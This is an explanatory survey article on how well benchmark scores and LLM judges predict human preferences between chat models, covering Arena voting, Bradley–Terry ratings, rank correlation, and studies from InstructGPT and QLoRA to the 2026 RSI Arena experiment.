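# Finding tasks whose scores predict how people judge chat models

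## What does it mean for a task score to match human judgement?

Companies that build chat models compare them in two broad ways. They ask people which model gives better answers, or they give every model the same questions and add up the scores. People's opinions are usually closer to what a developer wants to know, but they differ from person to person and take longer to collect than scores, which can be ready overnight. Researchers are increasingly studying how far scores can replace these opinions, and which questions and scoring methods rank models in the same order as people would.

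### Models, tasks and judges

A chat model begins as a base model, a network that has learned only to continue text. Given a question, a base model may answer it or continue with more questions, since both are plausible continuations. In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ten AI agents each turn the same NVIDIA base model into an assistant. The base model did not end its answers because its training had never covered the marker that closes a turn, so every agent had to teach its model to stop. Developers turn base models into assistants by fine-tuning them, which means training them further on example conversations and often on pairs of answers where one is better than the other.

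A task suite is a fixed set of items (questions or prompts) with a fixed scoring rule, and a benchmark is a published task suite. The scoring rule can greatly affect the score. On GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of 198 multiple-choice science questions, Huang and colleagues' scoring program looked for a last line naming the chosen option. One of the ten assistants left that line out of 1,504 of its 1,584 answers (each question came up eight times, with the options in different orders) and scored 2.3 out of 100. A person reading those answers might have judged many of them correct.

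Open-ended requests have no answer key, so developers often use an LLM judge, a language model that grades or compares other models' answers. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) describes such judges as cheaper and faster than human graders, and cites a 2023 experiment in which strong judges agreed with people more than 80% of the time on general chat tasks. Its background section also lists known faults, including sensitivity to which answer comes first.

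Human judgement here means what people say about the quality of an answer, not whether the answer improved their work. People can give their opinion as a rating, say from 1 to 5, or as a pairwise comparison, in which they read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Ratings are hard to compare across people because one person's 4 is another's 3. In *Chatbot Arena* (2024), Chiang, Zheng and colleagues chose pairwise comparisons because they saw no way to hold a large crowd to one grading standard. *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) cites older work, going back to 1927, that found pairwise choices more consistent than ratings on an absolute scale.

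With either method, the result can still depend on who is judging. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one LLM judge's scores with two sets of human ratings for the same 1,600 summaries. The correlation was between 0.43 and 0.61 with three experts, and between 0.03 and 0.07 with five crowdworkers.

### How Arena collects votes

The largest public collection of pairwise comparisons comes from Arena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. A visitor types any prompt, and two models, labelled A and B, answer side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting. On the original site, a visitor could choose either answer, "tie" or "both are bad". The site names the models only after the vote. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) points out that the platform picks the two models, so visitors cannot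 favour one by choosing it, and they cannot judge a model by its reputation.

Some rules help keep the voting blind. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast after the voter learns the models' names do not count towards the ranking. Chiang and colleagues also used keywords to filter out conversations containing the name of a model or its maker. After each vote, the site draws a new pair of models.

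Arena compares each pair of models on whatever its visitors ask, not on a fixed set of questions. This keeps the prompts fresh and close to real use, but no one can rerun last month's test on a new model. On 22 November 2026, the text leaderboard of Arena (2026) covered 427 models and was based on 9,241,799 votes.

### From votes to ratings

A raw win rate would mislead, because a model that mostly met weak opponents would look strong. Arena therefore fits Bradley–Terry ratings, which give each model one number, chosen so that differences between the numbers predict who wins. If models A and B have ratings a and b, then on the usual scale

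P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400))

When two models have equal ratings, the exponent is zero and the probability is one half. A lead of 100 points raises the probability to 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.25)), or about 64%, and a lead of 400 points gives odds of ten to one. The probability depends only on the difference between the ratings, so adding 50 points to every model's rating would not change it.

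Fitting finds the ratings that make the observed wins and losses in the votes most probable. A model that beats strong opponents gets a higher rating than one that beats weak opponents equally often. Huang and colleagues, who follow Arena's method, count a tie or a "both are bad" vote as half a win for each model.

Applied to the leaderboard of 22 November, the formula shows how close the leading models are. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon stood first at 1,527 and Gemini 4 Argon second at 1,520, a gap that corresponds to winning 51% of votes. The fifteenth model, at 1,493, would still win about 45% of its votes against the first. IBM's small Granite 4.1 8B, at 1,305, would win about 22%. (Arena's default ratings also include style control, a statistical adjustment for the length and formatting of answers, so these percentages apply to answers of similar style.)

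University of Michigan Engineering (2025) reported tests in which Bradley–Terry ratings could be accurate only when the models had similar numbers of comparisons. Glicko, a rating system used in e-sports, gave more consistent results when the numbers were uneven. Arena's numbers are uneven because new models keep arriving and the site does not draw every pair equally often. Its published ranking code, LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, now reweights the data to treat models with fewer comparisons fairly.

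### Why anyone wants a proxy

The most direct way to learn how people judge a model is to collect their votes, but a stable rating needs many of them. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* sets a minimum of 1,000 votes before a model's rating counts as stable, and usually more. In early 2024, the average model had about 8,000 votes, and the whole site received 1,000 to 2,000 a day. Even if every vote had involved the same new model, collecting 8,000 would have taken four to eight days.

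Smaller projects take longer to collect votes. *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar site for data analysis, where users have to inspect two complete reports before voting. The site took four months to gather 2,038 votes from 779 users on 12 models. Huang and colleagues collected 1,685 votes in four days at a conference and online, but only 1,291 passed their checks. They used only 795 of those in the ratings because they excluded battles in which the models could search the web. The ratings were still imprecise. One assistant was rated 1,025, with a 95% interval from 983 to 1,067 that included the ratings of three rivals.

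Automatic verdicts cost little by comparison. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) bought about 60,000 verdicts from five LLM judges for $157, about a quarter of a cent each. When an item has an answer key, the only significant expense is running the model.

The difference matters most while a model is still in training, when a developer has to choose among many unfinished versions. The ten agents in *RSI Arena* submitted 81 versions of their models in six days. A thousand votes on each version would have added up to 81,000 votes, and people voted only on the ten final models. In the meantime, the agents relied on tests they had written themselves, which ranged from 8 prompts to 1,400 questions. Each test was a proxy, a measurement used in place of human judgement. The agents had no way to find out whether their proxies were good before people voted.

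### The problem stated exactly

Gutierrez and colleagues give the problem a mathematical form. Take a set of models and a pool of M items. Let x(i, m) be the score of model i on item m, for example 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Give each item a weight w(m) and add up:

S(i) = w(1)·x(i, 1) + w(2)·x(i, 2) + … + w(M)·x(i, M)

An ordinary benchmark gives every item the same weight. Dropping an item is the same as giving it a weight of zero, so choosing items is a special case of reweighting them. The goal is to find weights for which the weighted score ranks models in the order people would. The final test must include only models that weren't used to set the weights.

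Without that last condition, the problem would be almost trivial. Gutierrez and colleagues work with 21,065 items. Five models can be ranked in only 120 ways, so a search through thousands of questions will almost certainly find some selection that matches the human ranking by luck. That match would tell a developer nothing about a sixth model, and developers need predictions for models that nobody has voted on yet.

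The task scores also only need to rank the models in the same order as people do. A suite could do this perfectly even if every model scored below 10%, and a suite with sensible-looking scores could still get the order wrong.

### Measuring how far two rankings agree

Two measures do most of the work. The first is Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ. For n models, take the difference d between each model's two ranks, square the differences and add them up:

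ρ = 1 − 6·Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give values around 0. The second measure, pairwise ranking accuracy, is the share of model pairs that the proxy puts in the same order as people do. A proxy that guesses at random gets about 50%, so 60% is a poor result.

Suppose a benchmark ranks five models 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and people rank them 2, 1, 3, 5, 4. The ranks differ by 1, 1, 0, 1 and 1, so the squared differences add up to 4, and Spearman's ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Of the ten possible pairs of models, the benchmark reverses the top two and the bottom two and orders the other eight correctly, so pairwise ranking accuracy is also 0.8.

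The two figures can differ. If people had ranked the same models 3, 1, 2, 4, 5, two pairs would again be wrong, but ρ would drop to 0.7. This is because ρ squares the differences in rank, so a model that is off by two places counts for more than two models that are each off by one. Pairwise ranking accuracy is probably the more natural measure for a developer who only wants to know which of two versions to release.

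Both can be high by chance when there are few models. Of the 120 possible orders of five models, eight give a ρ of 0.8 or more, so a random order would do as well as the benchmark in the example about one time in fifteen. Huang and colleagues note that with ten models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.65 in either direction to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. With a hundred models, the threshold falls to about 0.2. Testing many benchmarks on the same few models makes a chance result more likely. Of twenty benchmarks with no relation to human judgement, one on average would pass the 5% threshold. The choice of models also affects the correlation, which shrinks when all of them are of similar quality, an effect known as range restriction.

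### Agreement on answers and agreement on models

An LLM judge can match people in two ways, which researchers have often treated as the same. It can pick the same answer as a person in a single comparison, or it can produce the same ranking of models as people do once many comparisons are added up. A judge that does one of these well may not do the other well.

Two judges can agree with human votes equally often and still rank models differently. Suppose people prefer model A to model B in 64% of votes, and each judge agrees with 80% of those votes. The first judge's errors are random: it picks a winner at random in 40% of comparisons and matches the voter in the rest. Over many comparisons, model A wins about 58% of this judge's verdicts, so its lead shrinks but it still ranks first. The second judge's errors all favour model B, so model A wins only 44% of its verdicts and ranks second,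 even over many comparisons.

Han and Kim measured both kinds of agreement on the same data. They used 4,000 Arena battles among nine models, with one human vote per battle. Five LLM judges decided every battle twice, once with the answers in each order. For single answers, they used Cohen's κ, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. For models, they compared the Bradley–Terry ranking from each judge's verdicts with the ranking from the human votes. The last column below gives the number of model pairs that each judge put in the same order as the human votes did, calculated from the published rank correlations.

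| LLM judge | κ, single answers | ρ, ranking of models | Pairs in human order (of 36) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.97 | 34 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.97 | 34 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.78 | 30 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.78 | 30 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.22 | 21 |

Agreement on single answers was low throughout, partly because single votes are noisy. When a visitor picks the answer that most readers would think worse, a good judge will disagree. Yet two of the judges, both small and cheap, ranked the nine models almost exactly as people did. The larger Claude models did less well, placing Claude Opus 4 fourth when the votes put it seventh. Luna, which ran with its reasoning switched off, scored Anthropic's models far more generously than the voters had. Han and Kim could not tell whether that setting caused the difference.

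More verdicts helped only the judges that had no strong lean. On the 23 pairs of models where the human preference was clear, 25 verdicts per pair were enough for Haiku and Flash-Lite to reach the human conclusion on 22 pairs, while eight pairs needed 50 or more human votes to reach it. Luna did not settle on the human conclusion for 16 of the 23 pairs with any number of verdicts up to 100.

A developer who saw only the verdicts could not have known which judge was which. Comparing judges with each other is only a partial safeguard, since Haiku and Flash-Lite come from different companies and still both got the same pair wrong out of 23. Han and Kim advise first collecting a small set of human votes and using it to choose the judge.

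## Why did fine-tuning for chat separate benchmark scores from human judgement?

Researchers designed many standard benchmarks for base models. A base model may have learned the answer to a question and still write nothing usable. For example, the untuned model that Huang and colleagues gave their agents never ended its answers. *Look at the Text* (2024) describes how researchers got round this by showing the model a question with its options and comparing the probabilities it assigned to each option as the next piece of text. The most probable option counted as its answer.

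Researchers have often scored MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to law, by comparing the probabilities a model gives to the answer letters. If the right answer is C and the model gives "C" a probability of 0.4 and every other letter less, it earns the point without writing a sentence.

Fine-tuning for chat mostly changes behaviour that this method doesn't measure. It teaches a model to answer the request, choose a length and layout, follow instructions such as "in two paragraphs", and stop. Someone comparing two answers sees all of this, but fine-tuning may hardly change the probabilities of the four answer letters. Two models can therefore tie on the benchmark even when any user would find one far better.

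The method can also record a different answer from the one a chat model would write. Chat models tend to open with words like "Sure" or "The answer is", so the four letters together might have only 2% of the probability for the first word. The scoring program still compares them. *My Answer is C* (2024) checked the top-ranked letter against the answer each model wrote, and concluded that the letter "heavily misrepresents" the written answer in instruction-tuned models (those fine-tuned to follow instructions, including chat models). The letter also depended more on the prompt's layout than the written answer did. *Look at the Text* found that models generally scored higher on MMLU when graded on their written answers.

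### InstructGPT

The best-known early evidence of the split came from OpenAI. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, started from GPT-3, a base model with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and from two smaller versions of it. They hired about 40 contractors as labellers and trained the models in three steps:

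1. Labellers wrote good answers to prompts, and the models learned to imitate them. This used about 13,000 prompts.
2. Labellers ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. About 33,000 prompts went into training a reward model, which gives an answer a score that predicts how labellers would rank it.
3. Reinforcement learning adjusted the models so that their answers earned higher scores from the reward model.

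The team called the resulting models InstructGPT and tested them on prompts from customers whose data it had not used in training. Labellers preferred answers from the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those from the full GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. When both models had 175 billion parameters, labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when the team gave GPT-3 a carefully chosen prompt with examples of how to follow instructions.

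The labellers may have favoured InstructGPT because it was trained to match their preferences. To check this, Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group who had produced no training data, and this group preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as the first. The results also changed little on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3.

The team also compared InstructGPT with models trained on FLAN and T0, two collections of public benchmark tasks, such as classification and question answering, with an instruction added to each task. They fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on about a million examples from each collection. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN version 78% of the time and to the T0 version 79% of the time. Both versions did better than plain GPT-3 but worse than a model that had gone through only InstructGPT's first training step, which used 13,000 prompts.

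Ouyang and colleagues explained this by the difference between customers' prompts and public datasets. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of the prompts, while classification and question answering made up about 18%. Public datasets tend to favour classification and question answering because a program can score the answers. The team also suspected that the inputs in public datasets varied too little.

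The comparison favours InstructGPT, because its training prompts came from the same source as the test prompts. The 78% and 79% therefore don't measure how bad the public collections are in general. They do show that a million examples of benchmark-style tasks were a poor substitute for a much smaller number of real requests.

The training that led people to prefer the model's answers also lowered its scores on two reading-comprehension datasets (SQuAD and DROP), on HellaSwag, where a model has to pick the sensible ending to a passage, and on French-to-English translation. A developer who looked only at those four scores would have kept GPT-3. The team recovered much of the loss by mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the third step. HellaSwag scores then rose above GPT-3's, although the other three stayed below. Labellers' preferences hardly changed, despite the clear improvement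 in scores.

But labellers were responding to more than politeness. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3's.

### How little the stored knowledge moved

Ouyang and colleagues report that fine-tuning the full-size InstructGPT took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, less than 2% of the 3,640 used for GPT-3's original training. So little training probably didn't add much knowledge.

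OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports that GPT-4 averaged 73.7% on multiple-choice questions from a range of professional and school exams before training on human feedback, and 74.0% after. The averages hid some changes. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) compared the same two versions on medical exam questions and found that the base model scored 3–5% higher than the released version.

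OpenAI did not publish human ratings of the untuned GPT-4, so we can't compare the exam scores of the tuned and untuned models with people's preferences between them. In OpenAI's report, labellers preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5 on 70.2% of 5,214 prompts, but those models belong to different generations, and GPT-4 was also far ahead on MMLU (86.4% to 70.0%). Benchmarks and people can agree quite well about two models when one has had much better original training, but they start to disagree when the difference lies in the fine-tuning.

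Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, generalised this into the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which holds that a model learns nearly all of its knowledge and abilities in its original training, and that fine-tuning teaches it which style and format to use with people. To test this, they fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on just 1,000 carefully chosen examples. People judged its answers at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons, and preferred them overall to those of a model of the same size trained on 52,000 examples. Adding 30 sample conversations, probably too few to teach the model much about the world, raised the share of its conversational replies that the team rated excellent from 45% to 76%.

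### Better answers from worse predictions

Multiple-choice tests were not the only measurement to come apart from human judgement. The standard way to check a base model is perplexity, which measures how well it predicts text that it did not train on. For a text of N tokens (words or parts of words),

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · Σ log p(token))

where p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that gave every token a probability of one tenth would have a perplexity of 10. Lower is better, and a rise during training normally tells the developer to stop.

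During LIMA's training, its perplexity on 2,000 held-out answers from the question site Stack Exchange rose, but so did the quality of its own answers, as graded by ChatGPT. Zhou and colleagues had no automatic measure to rely on, so they picked the final version by hand, using 50 prompts. Ouyang and colleagues saw the same pattern with human raters, which makes the use of ChatGPT as a grader less of a concern. Their models got worse at predicting held-out answers after a single pass through the training examples, yet further passes improved human ratings.

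A likely reason is that perplexity depends on the exact words of one writer. As a model settles into a consistent way of answering, it gives less probability to other wordings, including good ones. Its perplexity then rises even if the answer it writes, which is all a user reads, has improved.

### One base model, eight training sets

*QLoRA* (2023), which introduced a low-memory method of fine-tuning, contains something close to a controlled experiment. The paper fine-tuned copies of LLaMA, a family of base models from Meta, on eight public datasets. It tested the copies on MMLU and on the Vicuna benchmark, a set of 80 chat prompts, where GPT-4 graded each answer alongside ChatGPT's. The table gives the results for the 13-billion-parameter model. The chat score is the copy's total as a percentage of ChatGPT's.

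| Training data | MMLU (%) | Chat score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| FLAN v2 | 51.4 | 47.0 |
| Unnatural Instructions | 48.1 | 60.5 |
| Alpaca | 47.8 | 69.4 |
| OASST1 | 46.4 | 90.4 |
| HH-RLHF | 44.6 | 62.5 |
| Longform | 43.2 | 53.6 |
| Chip2 | 41.6 | 59.5 |
| Self-Instruct | 33.3 | 49.1 |

Without any fine-tuning, the model scored 46.9 on MMLU. Fine-tuning on FLAN v2, a later version of the collection that Ouyang and colleagues had used, gave the best MMLU score and the worst chat score. The pattern was the same at 65 billion parameters, where the untuned model scored 63.4 on MMLU. The copy trained on FLAN v2 scored 63.9 on MMLU and 48.4 in chat, while the copy trained on OASST1, a set of conversations written by volunteers, scored 62.2 and 99.3. The two copies were only 1.7 points apart on MMLU, and the one that was much worse at chat scored higher.

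The rank correlation between the two columns is only 0.14. Without FLAN v2, it rises to 0.71, although seven models are too few to make that figure statistically significant. *QLoRA* suggests that scores depend on how closely the training data resemble the test, and FLAN v2 resembles MMLU. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a developer can raise a benchmark score without improving the chat model than that benchmark scores and chat quality are always unrelated.

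GPT-4 is also an imperfect stand-in for people. Over the models that both judged, its ranking had a correlation of 0.55 with the human one. The published human ratings cover only the strongest models, including four sizes of Guanaco, the name given to the OASST1 copies:

| Guanaco size (parameters) | MMLU (%) | Rating from people | Rating from GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 36.6 | 1,010 | 879 |
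| 13 billion | 46.4 | 975 | 913 |
| 33 billion | 57.0 | 1,009 | 992 |
| 65 billion | 62.2 | 1,023 | 1,022 |

The ratings come from pairwise comparisons and use the same scale as Arena's. People rated the largest model only 13 points above the smallest, which means it would win about 52% of comparisons between the two, even though their MMLU scores were 26 points apart. The comparison used 80 prompts and the raters often disagreed, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference. Still, fine-tuning on the same conversations seems to have made a small model and a large one look much alike to people on everyday requests.

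### Copies that raters liked

The benchmark may have been right, and the people may have been missing something. In 2023 many groups were fine-tuning open models on ChatGPT's answers and announcing that the copies nearly matched the original. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues built such copies for *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). About 70 crowdworkers compared the copies' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, and rated around 70% of the best copy's answers as equal or better.

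The team then tested factual knowledge with Natural Questions, a set of short questions with answers in Wikipedia:

| Model | Before copying ChatGPT | After |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 7 billion parameters | 17 | 10 |
| LLaMA, 13 billion parameters | 20 | 15 |

ChatGPT scored 31 on this test, and training models to copy its answers had moved their scores further from that. The copies also did no better than their base models on MMLU or on a test of programming. They had learned ChatGPT's style, such as when to use a list: when ChatGPT answered with one, the base model did so 13% of the time and the most heavily trained copy 81%. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that raters who lacked the expertise or time to check the answers had missed factual errors because the answers were confident and well organised.

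The raters were responding partly to a real improvement for users. LLaMA often failed to follow instructions at all, while the copies stayed on task. The 70% also includes ties. However, the team had removed programming prompts because crowdworkers couldn't review them reliably, and those prompts might have exposed the copies' weaknesses.

Training aimed at the test worked much better. After training on 6,000 synthetic examples in the style of Natural Questions, the two models scored 22 and 27. This repeats the FLAN v2 effect. Neither measurement was reliable on its own, because raters could overlook missing knowledge, and a few thousand well-chosen examples could raise a benchmark score with no sign that the model had become a better assistant.

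Nathan Lambert, then at the AI company Hugging Face, criticized two ways of evaluating chat models in the 2023 Interconnects essay *Evaluating and uncovering open LLMs*. The leaderboard run by Lambert's own team consisted entirely of multiple-choice tests at the time. In the main alternative, Chatbot Arena, Lambert suspected that most voters were technical people and that many wins came from choosing an acceptable answer over a poor one. "Neither are exactly what we want," Lambert wrote. Lambert cared about whether customers came away satisfied with the task completed, and expected companies to need live tests on their own customers to find out. Until then, Lambert recommended writing a few hundred private prompts and having people judge the answers.

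### What still holds in 2026

Later work on much stronger models has also found that fine-tuning can leave benchmark scores flat or even lower them. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (Munjal, Christophe and colleagues, 2026) compared eight base models, ranging from 0.6 billion to a trillion parameters, with their instruction-tuned versions. The study counted a problem as solved if any of a model's 20 attempts was right.

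On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, most of the medium and large base models scored slightly higher than their tuned versions when the prompt included eight worked examples. Kimi-K2, the largest, scored 97.9% as a base model and 95.8% after tuning. Small models gained more from tuning, at least on harder problems. A 3-billion-parameter Llama went from 29% to 67% on the Math-500 test. On clinical calculations, six of the eight base models beat their tuned versions.

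The most striking result is also the least reliable. Without worked examples, the tuned Kimi-K2 fell 31 points behind its base model on GSM8K, and the tuned 70-billion-parameter Llama fell 33 points behind. But a model that solves 96% of these problems after seeing eight examples can still do school mathematics. Munjal and colleagues also made the base models start each attempt with a different first word, while the tuned models answered 20 times with some randomness, which may produce less variety. Some of the gap probably comes from that difference. The experiment included no human ratings, and a score based on 20 attempts is weak evidence about the single answer that a user receives.

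Since 2022, many benchmarks have started to score what the model writes, an approach Munjal and colleagues also used, so a chat model's habits can affect its score. But the habits that affect it may be trivial, so the score doesn't necessarily measure what readers like. On Math-500, the tuned version of Qwen3-14B scored 10.8 points below its base model with one grading program and 0.8 points below with another.

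The claim that fine-tuning adds only style has held up less well. In his later book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Lambert agrees that the base model sets most of a chat model's potential, but rejects the word "superficial". He notes that reinforcement learning on mathematics problems can teach a base model to reason at length and raise its scores across a range of reasoning tests. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) compares two ways of training on mathematics problems. Imitating written solutions lowered scores on six unrelated benchmarks by 4 to 8 points on average, while reinforcement learning left them essentially unchanged. Reinforcement learning could also increase the share of mathematics problems that a model solved at least once in 32 attempts, which suggests that it expanded what the model could do rather than only making good answers more frequent.

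A more careful version of the old claim, that much of a model's ability is present before fine-tuning but hard to reach, remains plausible. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) asked how much extra information a model needs to do a task well, measured as the length of the shortest program that achieves that performance. In their experiments on mathematics, translation and instruction following, base models could reach strong scores, but sometimes only with programs of megabytes or gigabytes. After fine-tuning, programs thousands of times shorter or more were enough for the same performance. If so, a benchmark that supplies worked examples or reads off probabilities would help the model reach its ability in a way that someone typing an ordinary question does not.

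## How well do standard benchmarks predict which chat models people prefer?

The experiments so far compared a few models at a time, usually to isolate one difference between them. To measure how well benchmarks predict human preference in general, researchers need many benchmark scores and many human judgements of the same models. The most favourable result comes from a study of four Llama models published in February 2025, and the most recent comes from both rounds of the RSI Arena experiment in October 2026. Much of the apparent disagreement between these results comes from which models each study compared and how few there were.

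### Four Llama models and 160 benchmarks

In *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues (2025) tested Meta's four Llama 2 chat models, which have 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters. They collected 160 benchmark scores for each model, counting every MMLU subject separately. The tests covered knowledge, reading, common sense, mathematics and programming.

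To measure human preferences, the team paid 2,104 people to compare the Llama models' answers with GPT-3.5's. The comparisons used 11,291 single prompts, such as a request for a minestrone recipe, and 2,081 longer conversations. At least three people rated each comparison on a scale from 1 (strongly prefer Llama) to 7 (strongly prefer GPT-3.5). The team then averaged the ratings within each of 55 areas, categories and subcategories of use.

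Across all 8,800 pairings of a benchmark score with a human rating, most correlations were strongly positive. The best predictors included HellaSwag, several MMLU subjects (nutrition and sociology among them) and ARC, a set of school science questions. A few tests of common sense and social reasoning, such as COPA and SIQA, were weak predictors.

One exception was safety prompts and prompts meant to provoke dishonest or harmful answers, where models with higher benchmark scores got worse ratings. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that more capable models may break safety rules more easily, or that the safety tests may not be very good. Another exception was language assistance (rewording a sentence, for example) and open question answering, where ratings had no clear relation to most benchmarks. The open question answering result surprised the team because some benchmarks were question-answering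 tests.

The team also tried to predict the ratings from benchmark scores. They fitted a linear regression to three of the models, used it to predict the fourth's ratings, and repeated this with each model left out in turn. Most predictions were close to the actual ratings.

### What four models can show

The human data are extensive, but each of the 8,800 correlations uses only four points, one per model. The four models belong to one family and differ mainly in size. If a benchmark score and a human rating both rise with size, they rank the models identically and ρ is 1, whatever the benchmark measures. Schaeffer and colleagues mostly report Pearson correlations, which use scores instead of ranks, but this hardly reduces the problem. For four models, two measures that both rise with each increase in size must have a Pearson correlation above one third, and it is usually much higher.

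Four models can be ranked in 24 ways, so two unrelated rankings match perfectly one time in 24 and are exact opposites equally often. A perfect correlation, positive or negative, would turn up by chance 8% of the time, which means no rank correlation among four models can pass the usual two-sided 5% test. One in six pairs of unrelated rankings would reach a ρ of 0.8 or more.

The study also reports that three underlying dimensions account for the whole table of correlations. This is because it compared only four models. Calculating a correlation involves subtracting each measure's average over the four models. The four resulting numbers add up to zero, so any three of them determine the fourth. Each benchmark and each human rating is therefore a point in a three-dimensional space, and the correlations between such points can contain at most three independent patterns. Random numbers would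 also have given three dimensions, and five models would have allowed four.

The regressions have a similar weakness. Each learns from about 150 benchmark scores for each of only three models, and the usual form of such a regression predicts the fourth model's rating as a weighted mixture of the other three ratings. When the fourth model is the one with 13 or 34 billion parameters, a guess between the ratings of the next smaller and next larger models will probably be close. A stricter test would compare the benchmarks' predictions with predictions from parameter count alone. Schaeffer and colleagues warn that four models may be too few to generalise from.

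Their results do show that people generally preferred the larger Llama 2 models, which also scored higher on most benchmarks. Scores and preferences don't always agree this well within a family. Across the four sizes of Guanaco in the *QLoRA* experiment, the rank correlation between MMLU scores and human ratings was only 0.4. But a developer rarely needs a benchmark to tell a 7-billion-parameter model from a 70-billion-parameter one. It is harder to choose between models of the same size that were fine-tuned differently.

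### Ten models from one base

RSI Arena comes close to testing that choice. Its ten models shared one base model, so they were the same size and differed only in how the AI agents fine-tuned them. Huang and colleagues scored the models on 20 benchmarks (16 for capability and four for safety) and compared the scores with ratings from blind votes.

To combine benchmarks with different scales, they measured how far each model had moved from the base model towards NVIDIA's own chat version, NVIDIA Instruct:

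progress = 100 × (model's score − base model's score) / (Instruct's score − base model's score)

On GPQA Diamond, for example, the base model scored 14.6 and NVIDIA Instruct scored 66.0. The model trained by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 46.0, which closed 61% of the gap. Each model's overall progress was the median of its progress on the 12 capability benchmarks where NVIDIA Instruct scored clearly higher than the base model. Using the median limits the effect of a single failure, such as leaving out the answer line on GPQA.

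Overall progress and human ratings had a rank correlation of 0.73, or 0.72 with style control. Both are above the significance threshold of about 0.65 for ten models, so the relation is unlikely to be pure chance. The estimate is imprecise, however, with a rough 95% interval of 0.2 to 0.9.

Individual benchmarks varied much more. WildBench (0.95) and Arena-Hard (0.85) came closest to the human ratings. Both use an LLM judge to assess answers to chat requests. WildBench put 41 of the 45 pairs of models in the same order as people did, and each of its four mistakes swapped two neighbouring models. That is unusually good for an LLM judge. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026), where a judge compared each model with a fixed opponent, the rankings agreed with Arena's on only about 74% of pairs on average.

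SciCode, a test of scientific programming, had a correlation of 0.82, although only 8% of the visitors' questions were about code. The correlations for competition mathematics were much lower, at 0.10 for AIME 2026 and −0.30 for HMMT. The published scores give a correlation of only 0.26 for MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU with more than 12,000 questions.

One model accounts for much of the disagreement between benchmark scores and people's preferences. The model from Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, which was trained on long worked solutions, had the highest MMLU-Pro score and scored 66.7 on AIME, against 20.0 for the next best. People ranked it eighth of ten with style control and ninth without. Leaving it out raises the correlation for MMLU-Pro from 0.26 to 0.60 and for AIME from 0.10 to 0.45.

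The test conditions probably contributed. They differed greatly between AIME and the arena, though the model's weights were the same. On AIME, the model could write up to 32,768 tokens, or 65,536 in a second attempt if it reached that limit, and its correct answers used a median of 6,475 tokens of reasoning. In the arena, every model was limited to 2,048 tokens per answer. In 8.6% of its answers there, the Muse-trained model used all 2,048 tokens on reasoning that the visitor never saw, and the site had to prompt it for a final answer.

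*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) compared rankings of commercial systems tested through their APIs, which programmers use, with rankings of the same systems tested through their chat interfaces. The correlation between the two rankings averaged 0.52 over nine benchmarks. For TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the correlation was 0.96, but it was only 0.11 for MMLU and 0.07 for GSM8K. A published score may therefore be a poor guide to the product that people judge.

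In RSI Arena, the median length of a model's answers predicted its rating about as well as the 12 benchmarks together, with a correlation of 0.78. DeepSeek's agent produced the lowest-rated model, and 21% of that model's answers were shorter than 150 characters. In single comparisons, the longer answer won 72% of decisive votes. Its share rose from 57% when the two answers were nearly the same length to 81% when one was more than 6.7 times as long as the other. Longer answers may also have been more complete, so people may not have been rewarding length itself.

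### The second round

Huang and colleagues then gave each agent the record of its model's battles (between 213 and 276 per model) and three more days to improve the model. People voted on the new models in a second arena. NVIDIA Instruct took part in both arenas unchanged, so the change in each model's rating relative to it could show whether the model had improved.

Eight of the ten models gained rating points on NVIDIA Instruct, with a median gain of 28 across all ten. The median change in benchmark progress was only 2 percentage points, and changes in progress had no clear relation to changes in rating (ρ = −0.19). The DeepSeek-trained model's median answer grew from 61 to 508 tokens, and the model gained 172 rating points but only 4 points of progress. The model trained by MiniMax M3.1 Flash gained 68 rating points but lost 18 points of progress, mostly because many of its answers no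 longer ended in the format that the scoring programs required.

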